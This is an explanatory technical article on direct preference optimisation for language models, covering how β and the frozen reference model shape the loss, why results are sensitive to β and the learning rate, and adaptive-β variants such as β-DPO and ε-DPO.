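# Hyperparameter sensitivity and the reference model in direct preference optimisation, and the methods that do without a reference

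## What does DPO optimise, and what are β and the reference model doing in it?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of its own starting point, and multiplies the result by a number, β. Both the reference model and β come from a short mathematical derivation, and much of the practical trouble with DPO stems from one or the other.

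Developers still use DPO widely. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes a DPO stage and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that went through one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that its open 70-billion-parameter model received DPO on a fixed dataset and then "online" DPO, which keeps the dataset's prompts but discards its responses; the 8-billion-parameter model received only online DPO. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO belongs to preference fine-tuning, which Lambert says mostly shapes style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

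### Probabilities, pairs and rewards

A language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then to the token after that, and so on. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

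Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. For example, a 20-token response with a log-probability of −40 averages −2 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 13.5%. The full response then has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion, which is unremarkable given how many different 20-token strings exist.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of example responses. It comes first in nearly every recipe. When Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, applied DPO directly to the base model Mistral 7B without SFT, the resulting model performed terribly on chat tests. But SFT provides no information about which responses are worse. That information comes from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

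To get from such pairs to something a computer can optimise, the field borrows a statistical model from 1952. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to about 95%. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation depends on this.

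Classical RLHF then proceeds in stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations. They fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs under Bradley–Terry. Finally they let the language model, now called the policy and written π_θ, generate responses, and adjust it so that the reward model scores them highly. Pure reward-seeking goes wrong here, because the reward model is only an estimate and a policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

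maximise: average reward of the policy's responses − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. In this objective, β is the number of units of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

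### From the objective to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the observation that this maximisation has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt and a reward function. Changing the sign and dividing by β turns the problem into minimising the average, over responses drawn from the policy π, of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model and reweighting every response according to its reward:

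π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the expression above gives KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy.

In this formula, a smaller β lets the reward move the optimal policy further from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 52.5% at β = 10, 73% at β = 1, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. However, no reward can raise the probability of a response to which the reference model gives zero probability, which limits the whole approach.

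Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every string the model could produce. The trick is to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any reward function thus has an equivalent description in terms of its own optimal policy. The last term still contains the intractable sum, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. The chosen and the rejected response answer the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels:

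r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · [ log( π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]

What remains is to put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown π_opt and to choose its parameters so that the observed preferences become as likely as possible. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the outcome in a compact notation. The policy gap is log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), the reference gap is the same quantity under π_ref, and the margin Δ is the policy gap minus the reference gap. The loss for one pair is then

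loss = −log σ(βΔ)

This is ordinary classification of pairs as correctly or incorrectly ordered. Training requires no separate reward model and, with a fixed dataset, no text generation. The loss also has no explicit KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as entering only implicitly, through the reference model inside the loss.

The argument holds only if the reference model stays frozen. Dropping log Z(x) from the minimisation was legitimate because Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and π_ref, none of which changes with the policy. If π_ref changed along with the policy, Z(x) would change too, and π_opt would no longer be the solution. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states the same assumption, that only the policy's own term varies during the optimisation. If the reference copied the policy after every update,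 Δ would return to zero at each step and the loss would not reflect how far training had already moved the model. Using the policy's own starting point as the frozen model is a convention that the algebra does not require. It makes Δ exactly zero when training begins, so the loss on every pair starts at log 2, about 0.693, whatever β is.

Some of the derivation's other assumptions are less secure. It assumes that a single reward score per response can explain people's pairwise choices, an assumption that IPO (identity preference optimisation) avoids. It also describes the policy that perfect optimisation would produce, whereas real training runs stop after one or a few passes over the data.

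### One pair, with numbers

Suppose that partway through training a pair looks like this.

| Response | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Policy minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −40 | −41 | +1 |
| Rejected | 30 | −42 | −41.5 | −0.5 |
| Chosen minus rejected | | 2 (policy gap) | 0.5 (reference gap) | 1.5 (margin Δ) |

The reference model already gave the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one, by 0.5. Training has widened that gap to 2, and the DPO loss counts only the increase of 1.5. The chosen response is now e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.6 times as likely.

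At β = 0.1, the product βΔ is 0.15, so the model's implied chance that the chosen response wins is σ(0.15), or 53.7%, and the loss is 0.621. At β = 0.01, the same policy gives a product of 0.015, an implied chance of 50.4% and a loss of 0.686, which is close to the starting value of 0.693. A response's length in tokens affects the DPO loss only through the summed log-probabilities.

Training on a pair takes three steps, which Tunstall and colleagues list for their model Zephyr. The frozen reference model computes the log-probabilities of both responses, the policy does the same, and the trainer then computes the loss from both sets and updates the policy.

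### What β and the reference model each contribute

DPO trains a change relative to the reference model, so two pairs can have the same Δ and the same loss while the policy treats them quite differently. If the reference gap in the example had been −3 and the policy gap −1.5, Δ would still be 1.5, but the policy would give the rejected response the higher probability. Whether the change is large enough for the policy to favour the chosen response therefore depends on the reference gap. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) stress in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that ranking a pair correctly by the implicit reward, β·log(π_θ/π_ref), does not guarantee that the trained model is more likely to produce the better response.

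β sets how large a margin counts as enough. If annotators choose y_w over y_l 73% of the time, the loss averaged over their votes is smallest when βΔ = 1, which means a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. A small β here permits, and even requires, a large departure from the reference model, as a weak penalty on divergence should. Most datasets, though, contain only one verdict per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however large Δ gets, so in practice much of the restraint that β provides in theory comes from the learning rate and from when training ends.

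Published descriptions of β disagree on its direction. *SP²DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate β for each pair, describes smaller values as giving softer updates and "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution", the reverse of the KL reading. Most of the disagreement arises because the KL reading concerns where training would end if run to completion, while the softer updates concern how fast it gets there, since β also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov adds that β is the KL penalty coefficient from the reinforcement-learning objective divided by a scale for how noisy the annotators' choices are. The usual derivation hides this scale by setting it to one. If Kruzhilov is right, there is little reason to expect one β to suit two datasets whose labels differ in reliability.

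Values of β also aren't directly comparable between versions of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for a summarisation task. *Olmo 3* (2025) sets β to 5, but its loss divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For the example pair, with responses of 20 and 30 tokens, this gives effective values of 0.25 and about 0.17, much nearer to the usual range.

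### The data and tests that recur

A large share of the evidence on DPO and its alternatives comes from one dataset, *UltraFeedback*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it by collecting 63,967 instructions from six existing sources and having four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4, rather than people, then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues turned the scores into pairs by taking the response with the highest mean score as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. They didn't always reject the lowest-scoring response because a random choice made the task harder and the data more varied. The resulting set has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

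"Trained on UltraFeedback" can also mean trained on its prompts with new responses. In half of the experiments in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) kept only the prompts, sampled five responses to each from the model they were about to train, and used a small scoring model to pick the best and the worst. These pairs resemble what the policy itself would write, and results on them may not match results on the original pairs.

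AlpacaEval 2, one of the two automatic tests that dominate the comparisons, has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges which response is better. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. The judge strongly favours longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the response, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero in the fitted equation gives the length-controlled win rate. Under the same two prompts, this rate moved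 only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction for length is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length instructions it was given. A lead of three or four points for one training method over another may therefore be partly due to the length of its responses.

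Arena-Hard is the harder of the two tests. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) took 200,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, grouped them by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500, most of them technical problems. A judge model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 twice, swapping their order the second time. For 20 leading models of early 2024, the test's ranking had a 93.2% correlation with the human ranking, compared with 91.9% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates without correcting for length.

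Both tests are still used, but with different judges. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) uses two open models as judges, from the Qwen and Gemma families. Scores from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not on the same scale, and the comparisons worth trusting are those between methods within a single study.

### Two complaints

The first complaint about DPO is that its results depend heavily on tuning, although Rafailov and colleagues presented it as a method that needs very little. Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes over a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is the chess-rating form of Bradley–Terry, and this gap means the best model would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model it started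 from was 176 points, so the choice of settings mattered more than the choice to use DPO, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which a model judged its own responses to build the preference pairs. With the standard β of 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt. The best configuration found, with β = 5, reached 13.56%, but simple SFT still did better.

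The second complaint is that DPO needs a reference model during training. The finished policy runs without it, but during training it has to stay in memory, or at least run once over all the data. Meng and colleagues count this extra memory and computation as a drawback of DPO. They add that DPO optimises a ratio to the reference model, whereas generation depends on the policy's own log-probability. Liu and colleagues worry that penalising departures from the SFT model may limit how much training can improve on it. Methods such as SimPO and ORPO replace the reference model in the loss with other terms.

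The complaint that DPO is sensitive to β is hard to separate from the complaint that it needs a reference model. ORPO, which has no reference model, outperformed DPO in its developers' tests, but DPO did better when Liu and colleagues tuned β carefully.

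## Why do results depend so much on β and the learning rate?

The learning rate scales every update to the policy's parameters. β scales both the margin inside the loss and the gradient, so the effects of the two settings partly overlap. On ordinary preference data, neither setting fixes a distance from the reference model at which training stops.

### What happens when β changes

Early recipes tended to copy one value. Zephyr and Tulu 2, another open recipe from 2023, both used β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues varied it for two 7-billion-parameter models, training each for three epochs (passes over the data) on UltraFeedback and otherwise following the Zephyr recipe. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, meaning the DPO loss on pairs held out of training. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

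| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

In both columns, results drop sharply when β falls just below its best value. Mistral gains about two points when β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, then loses nearly four when β is halved to 0.005. Tulu does best at 0.02. At 0.01 it scores below its starting point, and at 0.005 its output breaks down. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since a win rate near 15% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points.

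The win rate fell at small β even though the policy was still learning to prefer the chosen responses. Before DPO, Mistral gave the chosen response the higher probability in 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO, that share was 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005.

To see what had gone wrong, Liu and colleagues compared the log-probability of each token under the trained model and under the reference. A small portion of tokens had changed far more than the rest, and this portion grew as β shrank. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which ends a response, lost the most probability. A model that is less likely to produce this token writes longer responses, and Mistral's mean response at β = 0.01 was about 75% longer than before DPO. The loss depends only on the sum of the log-probability differences over a whole response, so a sum of −10 has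 the same effect on the loss whether it is spread over 100 tokens or comes from a single token that has become about 22,000 times less likely.

Results are not this sensitive on every task. The sweeps in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) covered paraphrase detection, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

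Changing the learning rate or β made only a modest difference there, with β = 0.2 performing slightly better. This may be partly because a response that consists of a label can't get longer.

Random variation can also look like sensitivity to β. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps at each of 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. Mistral-7B's score on logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative everywhere else, including at 0.009, while Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly over the same range. The logic score averages only three questions. Its three positive values lie between 0.04 and 0.16, and five runs at β = 0.006 that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Pollanen describes the Mistral pattern as a phase transition, but the sweep is better evidence that one run per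 setting is too few than that a narrow range of β has a special effect.

### β enters the gradient twice

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

d loss / dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The minus sign means that raising Δ lowers the loss. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, the change in the parameters is the learning rate, times β·σ(−βΔ), times the direction in which Δ rises fastest. For the example pair from the previous section, with Δ = 1.5, the factor β·σ(−βΔ) comes to

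- 0.1 × σ(−0.15) = 0.1 × 0.463 = 0.0463 at β = 0.1
- 0.01 × σ(−0.015) = 0.01 × 0.496 = 0.0050 at β = 0.01

The pair and the policy are the same in both cases, but the smaller β gives a push about nine times weaker.

The β in front of the sigmoid sets the size of the update. The β inside it sets the preference scale, which determines how large a margin must be before the pair has little effect. At Δ = 0 the sigmoid term is one half. It drops to one tenth when βΔ reaches 2.2, which takes a margin of 22 at β = 0.1 and of 220 at β = 0.01. Lowering β therefore makes each update smaller but lets a pair keep affecting the policy until its margin is much larger. As a result, the policy stays nearer the reference in a short run but ends up further from it in a long one.

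Kruzhilov set out to measure the two effects. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human-annotated pairs, for six epochs of SGD at a fixed learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If β were simply a brake on KL divergence, the divergence should rise steadily as β falls. It did not:

| β | KL per token | Mean margin Δ on validation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
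| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

As β decreases from the top of the range to about 0.0025, the policy moves further from the reference model, as the standard interpretation of β predicts. Below that the relation reverses, and at β = 0.0005 the policy stays close to the reference model. The gradients at the first step were proportional to β to within about 2%, which suggests that the reversal comes from the factor of β that multiplies the gradient.

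A simple stopping rule reproduces the shape. Suppose that updates to a pair become negligible once β·σ(−βΔ) falls below some tolerance τ, which stands in for random noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the factor equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The factor is largest at the start of training, where it equals β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the factor never exceeds the tolerance τ and the policy does not change. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above the dead zone, the stopping margin rises until β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines, roughly as log(β/τ)/β. The peak in the data, between 0.0025 and 0.003, implies a τ of about 0.0006 and a dead zone that ends near 0.0012.

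The location of the peak doesn't test the rule, because Kruzhilov takes τ from that same peak. The rest of the curve is a partial test. It has the right shape, but the mean margins are only about a third as high as the formula gives. The rule describes one sweep well, but a developer can't yet use it to choose β for a new dataset, because τ isn't known until someone has run the sweep.

### How much of this AdamW hides

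Most language-model training uses AdamW rather than SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Multiplying every gradient by β also multiplies the divisor by β, so the β in front cancels. The cancellation is inexact only because AdamW adds a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When β is small enough to make the gradients comparable to this constant, the updates shrink too.

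For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov estimates that half of the update disappears at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ early in training, and at 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ by the end. Consistent with these estimates, AdamW runs with β at or below 10⁻⁶ kept a loss near log 2 and a KL divergence near zero, while a run at 10⁻³ learned normally. The usual range of β, 0.01 to 0.2, is thousands of times higher than the estimated values.

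In Liu and colleagues' results, a smaller β took the policy too far, which is the opposite of what the dead zone would do, so the dead zone does not explain why their small-β models did badly. Their result is expected if AdamW removes the β that multiplies the gradient but leaves the one inside the sigmoid. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent pattern from a joint sweep of β and the learning rate, using a language model that edits molecules to improve their properties. Higher learning rates generally produced larger improvements and less similarity to the original molecule, and larger values of β had the opposite effect.

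AdamW can also weaken the slowdown that β should cause as margins grow. The gradient contains the factor σ(−βΔ), and if this factor shrinks for all pairs together, AdamW's divisor shrinks too and partly restores the step size.

### Why loss curves cannot be compared across β

The loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product, so a developer who tries several values of β can't pick the best one by loss alone. For example, a loss of 0.521 corresponds to βΔ ≈ 0.38, which is a margin of 38 at β = 0.01 and of 19 at β = 0.02.

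Kruzhilov compared two SGD runs on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, the other with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. The product of β and the learning rate is the same in both, so under the stopping rule they should stall at the same βΔ. After six epochs their validation losses were nearly equal, at 0.5210 and 0.5219, but their KL divergences from the reference were 0.81 and 0.28 per token, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 had a tenfold difference in KL. Matched runs don't always have such similar losses. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset of human preferences, the losses of two matched runs differed by up to 0.03. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β, which makes such runs distinguishable.

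Validation loss would be a doubtful guide even without this problem. In the grid of Mahadik and colleagues, the setting with the lowest validation loss was on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst on chat benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, this setting was the worst. When they compared learning rates only within a single β, so that the losses were comparable, the rank correlation between low loss and good benchmark results still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Liu and colleagues chose their checkpoints by validation loss, which is also a reason for caution about the table at the start of this section.

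### Why β alone does not limit the drift

If everyone who judged a pair preferred y_w to y_l, which is always the case when there is only one judgement, the Bradley–Terry model has to give y_w a 100% chance of winning. For any positive β, σ(βΔ) equals 1 only when Δ is infinite. A large β makes the loss flatten out sooner, but the minimum is still at infinity, where the rejected response has no probability relative to the chosen one. The KL penalty in the original objective has a finite weight, so it can't offset an infinite difference in reward.

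Azar and colleagues made this argument for IPO, which gives the margin a finite target:

IPO loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

The target margin is 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. If the margin exceeds the target, the gradient changes sign and reduces it. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on a synthetic bandit problem, a choice among a few fixed actions, and found that DPO could overfit where IPO did not.

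IPO still needs tuning. In the form above, its gradient at the start of training is −1/β, so a smaller β gives larger updates under SGD, the reverse of DPO. The survey multiplies the same loss by β², which keeps the minimum but changes the starting gradient to −β, so a learning rate that suits one implementation may fail badly in the other.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked out how the margins grow over time. They consider a single pair, treat training as continuous, and measure time t in units proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The DPO margin then grows at the rate β·σ(−βΔ). Starting from Δ = 0, the solutions are

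DPO: e^(βΔ) + βΔ = β²t + 1

IPO: Δ = (1/(2β)) · (1 − e^(−2β²t))

Take DPO with β = 0.1 and ask when the margin reaches 10. At that point βΔ = 1, the left-hand side is 2.718 + 1, and t comes out at 272. A margin of 20 takes until t = 839 and a margin of 30 until t = 2,209. Growth slows down but never ends. Solving the equations for two values of β gives these margins:

| Time t | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.01 |
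|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 44 | 5 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 69 | 218 | 5 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 92 | 457 | 5 | 50 |

At t = 1,000, the DPO run with the smaller β has a much smaller margin than the run with the larger β. The two margins are nearly equal at t = 10,000, and by t = 1,000,000 the smaller β has produced a margin five times as large. Lowering β can therefore reduce or increase the margin, depending on when training stops.

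When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, the DPO margin was 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while the IPO margin stayed near its target of 5. Six other models from five families showed the same difference, with DPO margins between 204 and 629.

However, a margin of 1,540 is far larger than the DPO equation predicts. With β = 0.1, the gradient factor for such a pair would be about 10⁻⁶⁸, so the margin should barely change. Xu and colleagues trained with AdamW on many pairs that share one set of parameters, so updates for a difficult pair also change the margins of easy ones. They therefore claim only that DPO margins have no limit and IPO margins do, which is enough to support Azar and colleagues' point. They describe the speed of growth with a constant fitted for each dataset size.

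### What label noise does

Wrong labels change the picture. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels have the two responses the wrong way round. The correct labels push the margin up with an average force of (1 − ε)·β·σ(−βΔ), and the flipped ones push it down with ε·β·σ(βΔ). The two balance when

Δ = (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε)

At this margin, the model's implied probability that the chosen response is preferred is exactly 1 − ε, the share of correct labels. With 10% of labels flipped, the margin settles at 22 for β = 0.1 and at 220 for β = 0.01. β determines where the margin settles only when some labels are wrong. For IPO, noise only lowers the target margin from 1/(2β) to (1 − 2ε)/(2β).

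Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping labels. With β = 0.1, the final DPO margin was 1,041 on clean data and 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. For the three runs with flipped labels, the formula alone predicts 29, 22 and 14. When they divided β by 4.4, a correction fitted to the clean run, the predictions rose to about 130, 97 and 61, close to the measured margins. The correction was nearer 1.9 on the full dataset, and they have no way of knowing it in advance.

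The balance also assumes that correct and flipped labels act on the same margin, but in a real dataset each pair usually has only one label. A large model trained for many epochs on the same pairs could memorise each mislabelled pair and push its margin without limit towards the wrong label. Label noise should therefore restrain DPO best when training is short or when many pairs resemble one another.

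### Why the best β moves

The best β seems to depend on the quality gap between the two responses in a pair, as well as on label errors. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained small Pythia models for one epoch on human preference dialogues in which the two responses were close in quality. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with the output of a weaker fine-tuned model, which made the two responses much easier to tell apart, a larger β helped. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a small β keeps widening the margin on pairs from which the model has little left to learn. The replacement also changed which model wrote the rejected responses, so the quality gap may not be the only cause. Wu and colleagues also found pairs with extreme reward differences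 in the original dataset, some of them probably mislabelled, which suggests that no single β suits every pair even within one dataset.

The starting model and the reference also matter. Liu and colleagues found that the best β rose from about 0.01 to 1 when they used a stronger, compatible model as the reference.

The best β changes with the learning rate. Under Kruzhilov's stopping rule, doubling the learning rate halves τ, which also halves the β at which the policy moves furthest. The relationship is less exact under AdamW, but a higher learning rate still moves the policy further in the same number of steps, and a larger β can partly offset this. A sweep over β at one learning rate therefore finds the best β for that rate, which may be a poor choice at another.

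More epochs have a similar effect, because t in the margin equations grows with the number of steps. A β of 0.01 that is harmless after one epoch can let the policy move too far from the reference after three. Published values of β are therefore hard to reuse unless the paper also reports the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of training.

Even a complete set of values may not work in a new setting. Mahadik and colleagues kept their SFT checkpoints but swapped the preference data for UltraFeedback, and the settings that had worked on the first dataset did not reliably work on the second. The best learning rate for chat also varied with model size, rising between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then falling as models grew to 14 billion. For the 4-billion-parameter model, β = 0.01 was best both for chat and for a group of fixed-answer benchmarks covering reasoning, truthfulness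 and instruction-following, but the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and five times higher for the benchmarks.

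## Can DPO be made less sensitive while keeping the reference model?

The best β depends on the data, the starting model and the learning rate, so several groups have tried to save developers from having to search for it. β-DPO and ε-DPO adjust β during training. The centred-softplus loss and length-normalised DPO keep β fixed but change what it multiplies. All four keep the reference model in the loss. A fifth method, based on mutual information, has the same aim but drops the reference model.

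### β-DPO: one β per batch

Wu and colleagues had found that pairs close in quality did better with a small β, and pairs far apart with a larger one. They estimate the gap within a pair from the reward difference that the policy itself implies, M = β₀Δ, where β₀ is an ordinary DPO value such as 0.1. Each batch, the group of pairs behind one update, then gets its own β:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α · (mean M in the batch − M₀)]

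M₀ is a running average of M over past batches, and α sets how strongly β responds. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1, a batch whose mean M is 1.5 gets a β of 0.13, and one whose mean is 0.5 gets 0.07. Because M₀ follows the average, β_batch stays close to β₀, so the rule can vary β between batches but can't correct a poorly chosen β₀.

β-DPO also filters out unusual pairs. It draws 80% of each batch for training and favours pairs whose M is near M₀. The pairs it leaves out tend to be those the policy already separates easily and those it ranks firmly the wrong way round.

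Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on human preference dialogues. These are win rates against the dataset's chosen responses, in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19 | 51.51 |
| Changing β only | 27.15 | 55.19 |
| Filtering only | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.18 | 57.07 |

For the smaller model, most of the gain comes from filtering, which a developer could use with a fixed β.

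Applying the rule to single pairs instead of batches gave worse results than plain DPO. On a dataset in which 40% of the pairs had a wide quality gap, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch rule 34.9% and the single-pair rule 16.8%. Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which receive extreme values of β. The formula can even make β negative. At α = 0.6, this happens to any pair whose M is more than 1.67 below M₀, and unless the code sets a floor on β, the loss then trains the policy towards the rejected response. Averaging over a batch makes this unlikely.

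### ε-DPO: one β per pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to set β for single pairs. For each pair, they estimate whether a slightly different β would have separated the two responses better. With ε a small number such as 0.01, the rule is:

- If the policy gap would be larger at a smaller β and smaller at a larger β, use β/(1 + ε).
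- If the reverse holds, use β/(1 − ε).
- Otherwise, keep β.

After each update, the mean β of the batch becomes the new starting value, so small changes can add up. If every pair received the lower value at ε = 0.01, β would fall to 37% of its initial value after 100 updates.

Training extra policies just to compare them would take far too much compute, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from the formula for the optimal policy. If π is the optimal policy at β, then the optimal policy at β/λ is proportional to π^λ · π_ref^(1−λ). They apply this to one token at a time, treating the current policy as if it were optimal. To estimate the policy at the smaller β, they multiply the current policy's raw token scores by (1 + ε) and subtract ε times the reference model's. DPO already runs both models, so the check needs no extra pass through either.

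The check is roughly a test of whether Δ is positive or negative. If the formula applied to whole responses, lowering β to β/(1 + ε) would change the policy gap by exactly εΔ, so the rule would lower β whenever Δ is positive and raise it whenever Δ is negative. Working token by token can reverse the decision for a particular pair, but Lee and colleagues still found that, on average, the pairs that call for a higher β have smaller reward differences.

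This is the opposite of β-DPO, which raises β when reward differences are large. Wu and colleagues regard raising β as caution, while Lee and colleagues regard it as a way to strengthen the gradient on confusing pairs. Each view is right for some pairs, because the gradient factor β·σ(−βΔ) grows with β when βΔ is below about 1.28 and shrinks with β above that. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.13 increases the factor by 27% for the example pair, with Δ = 1.5, but reduces it by 11% for a pair with Δ = 15. AdamW doesn't cancel this effect, because β differs between pairs in the same batch.

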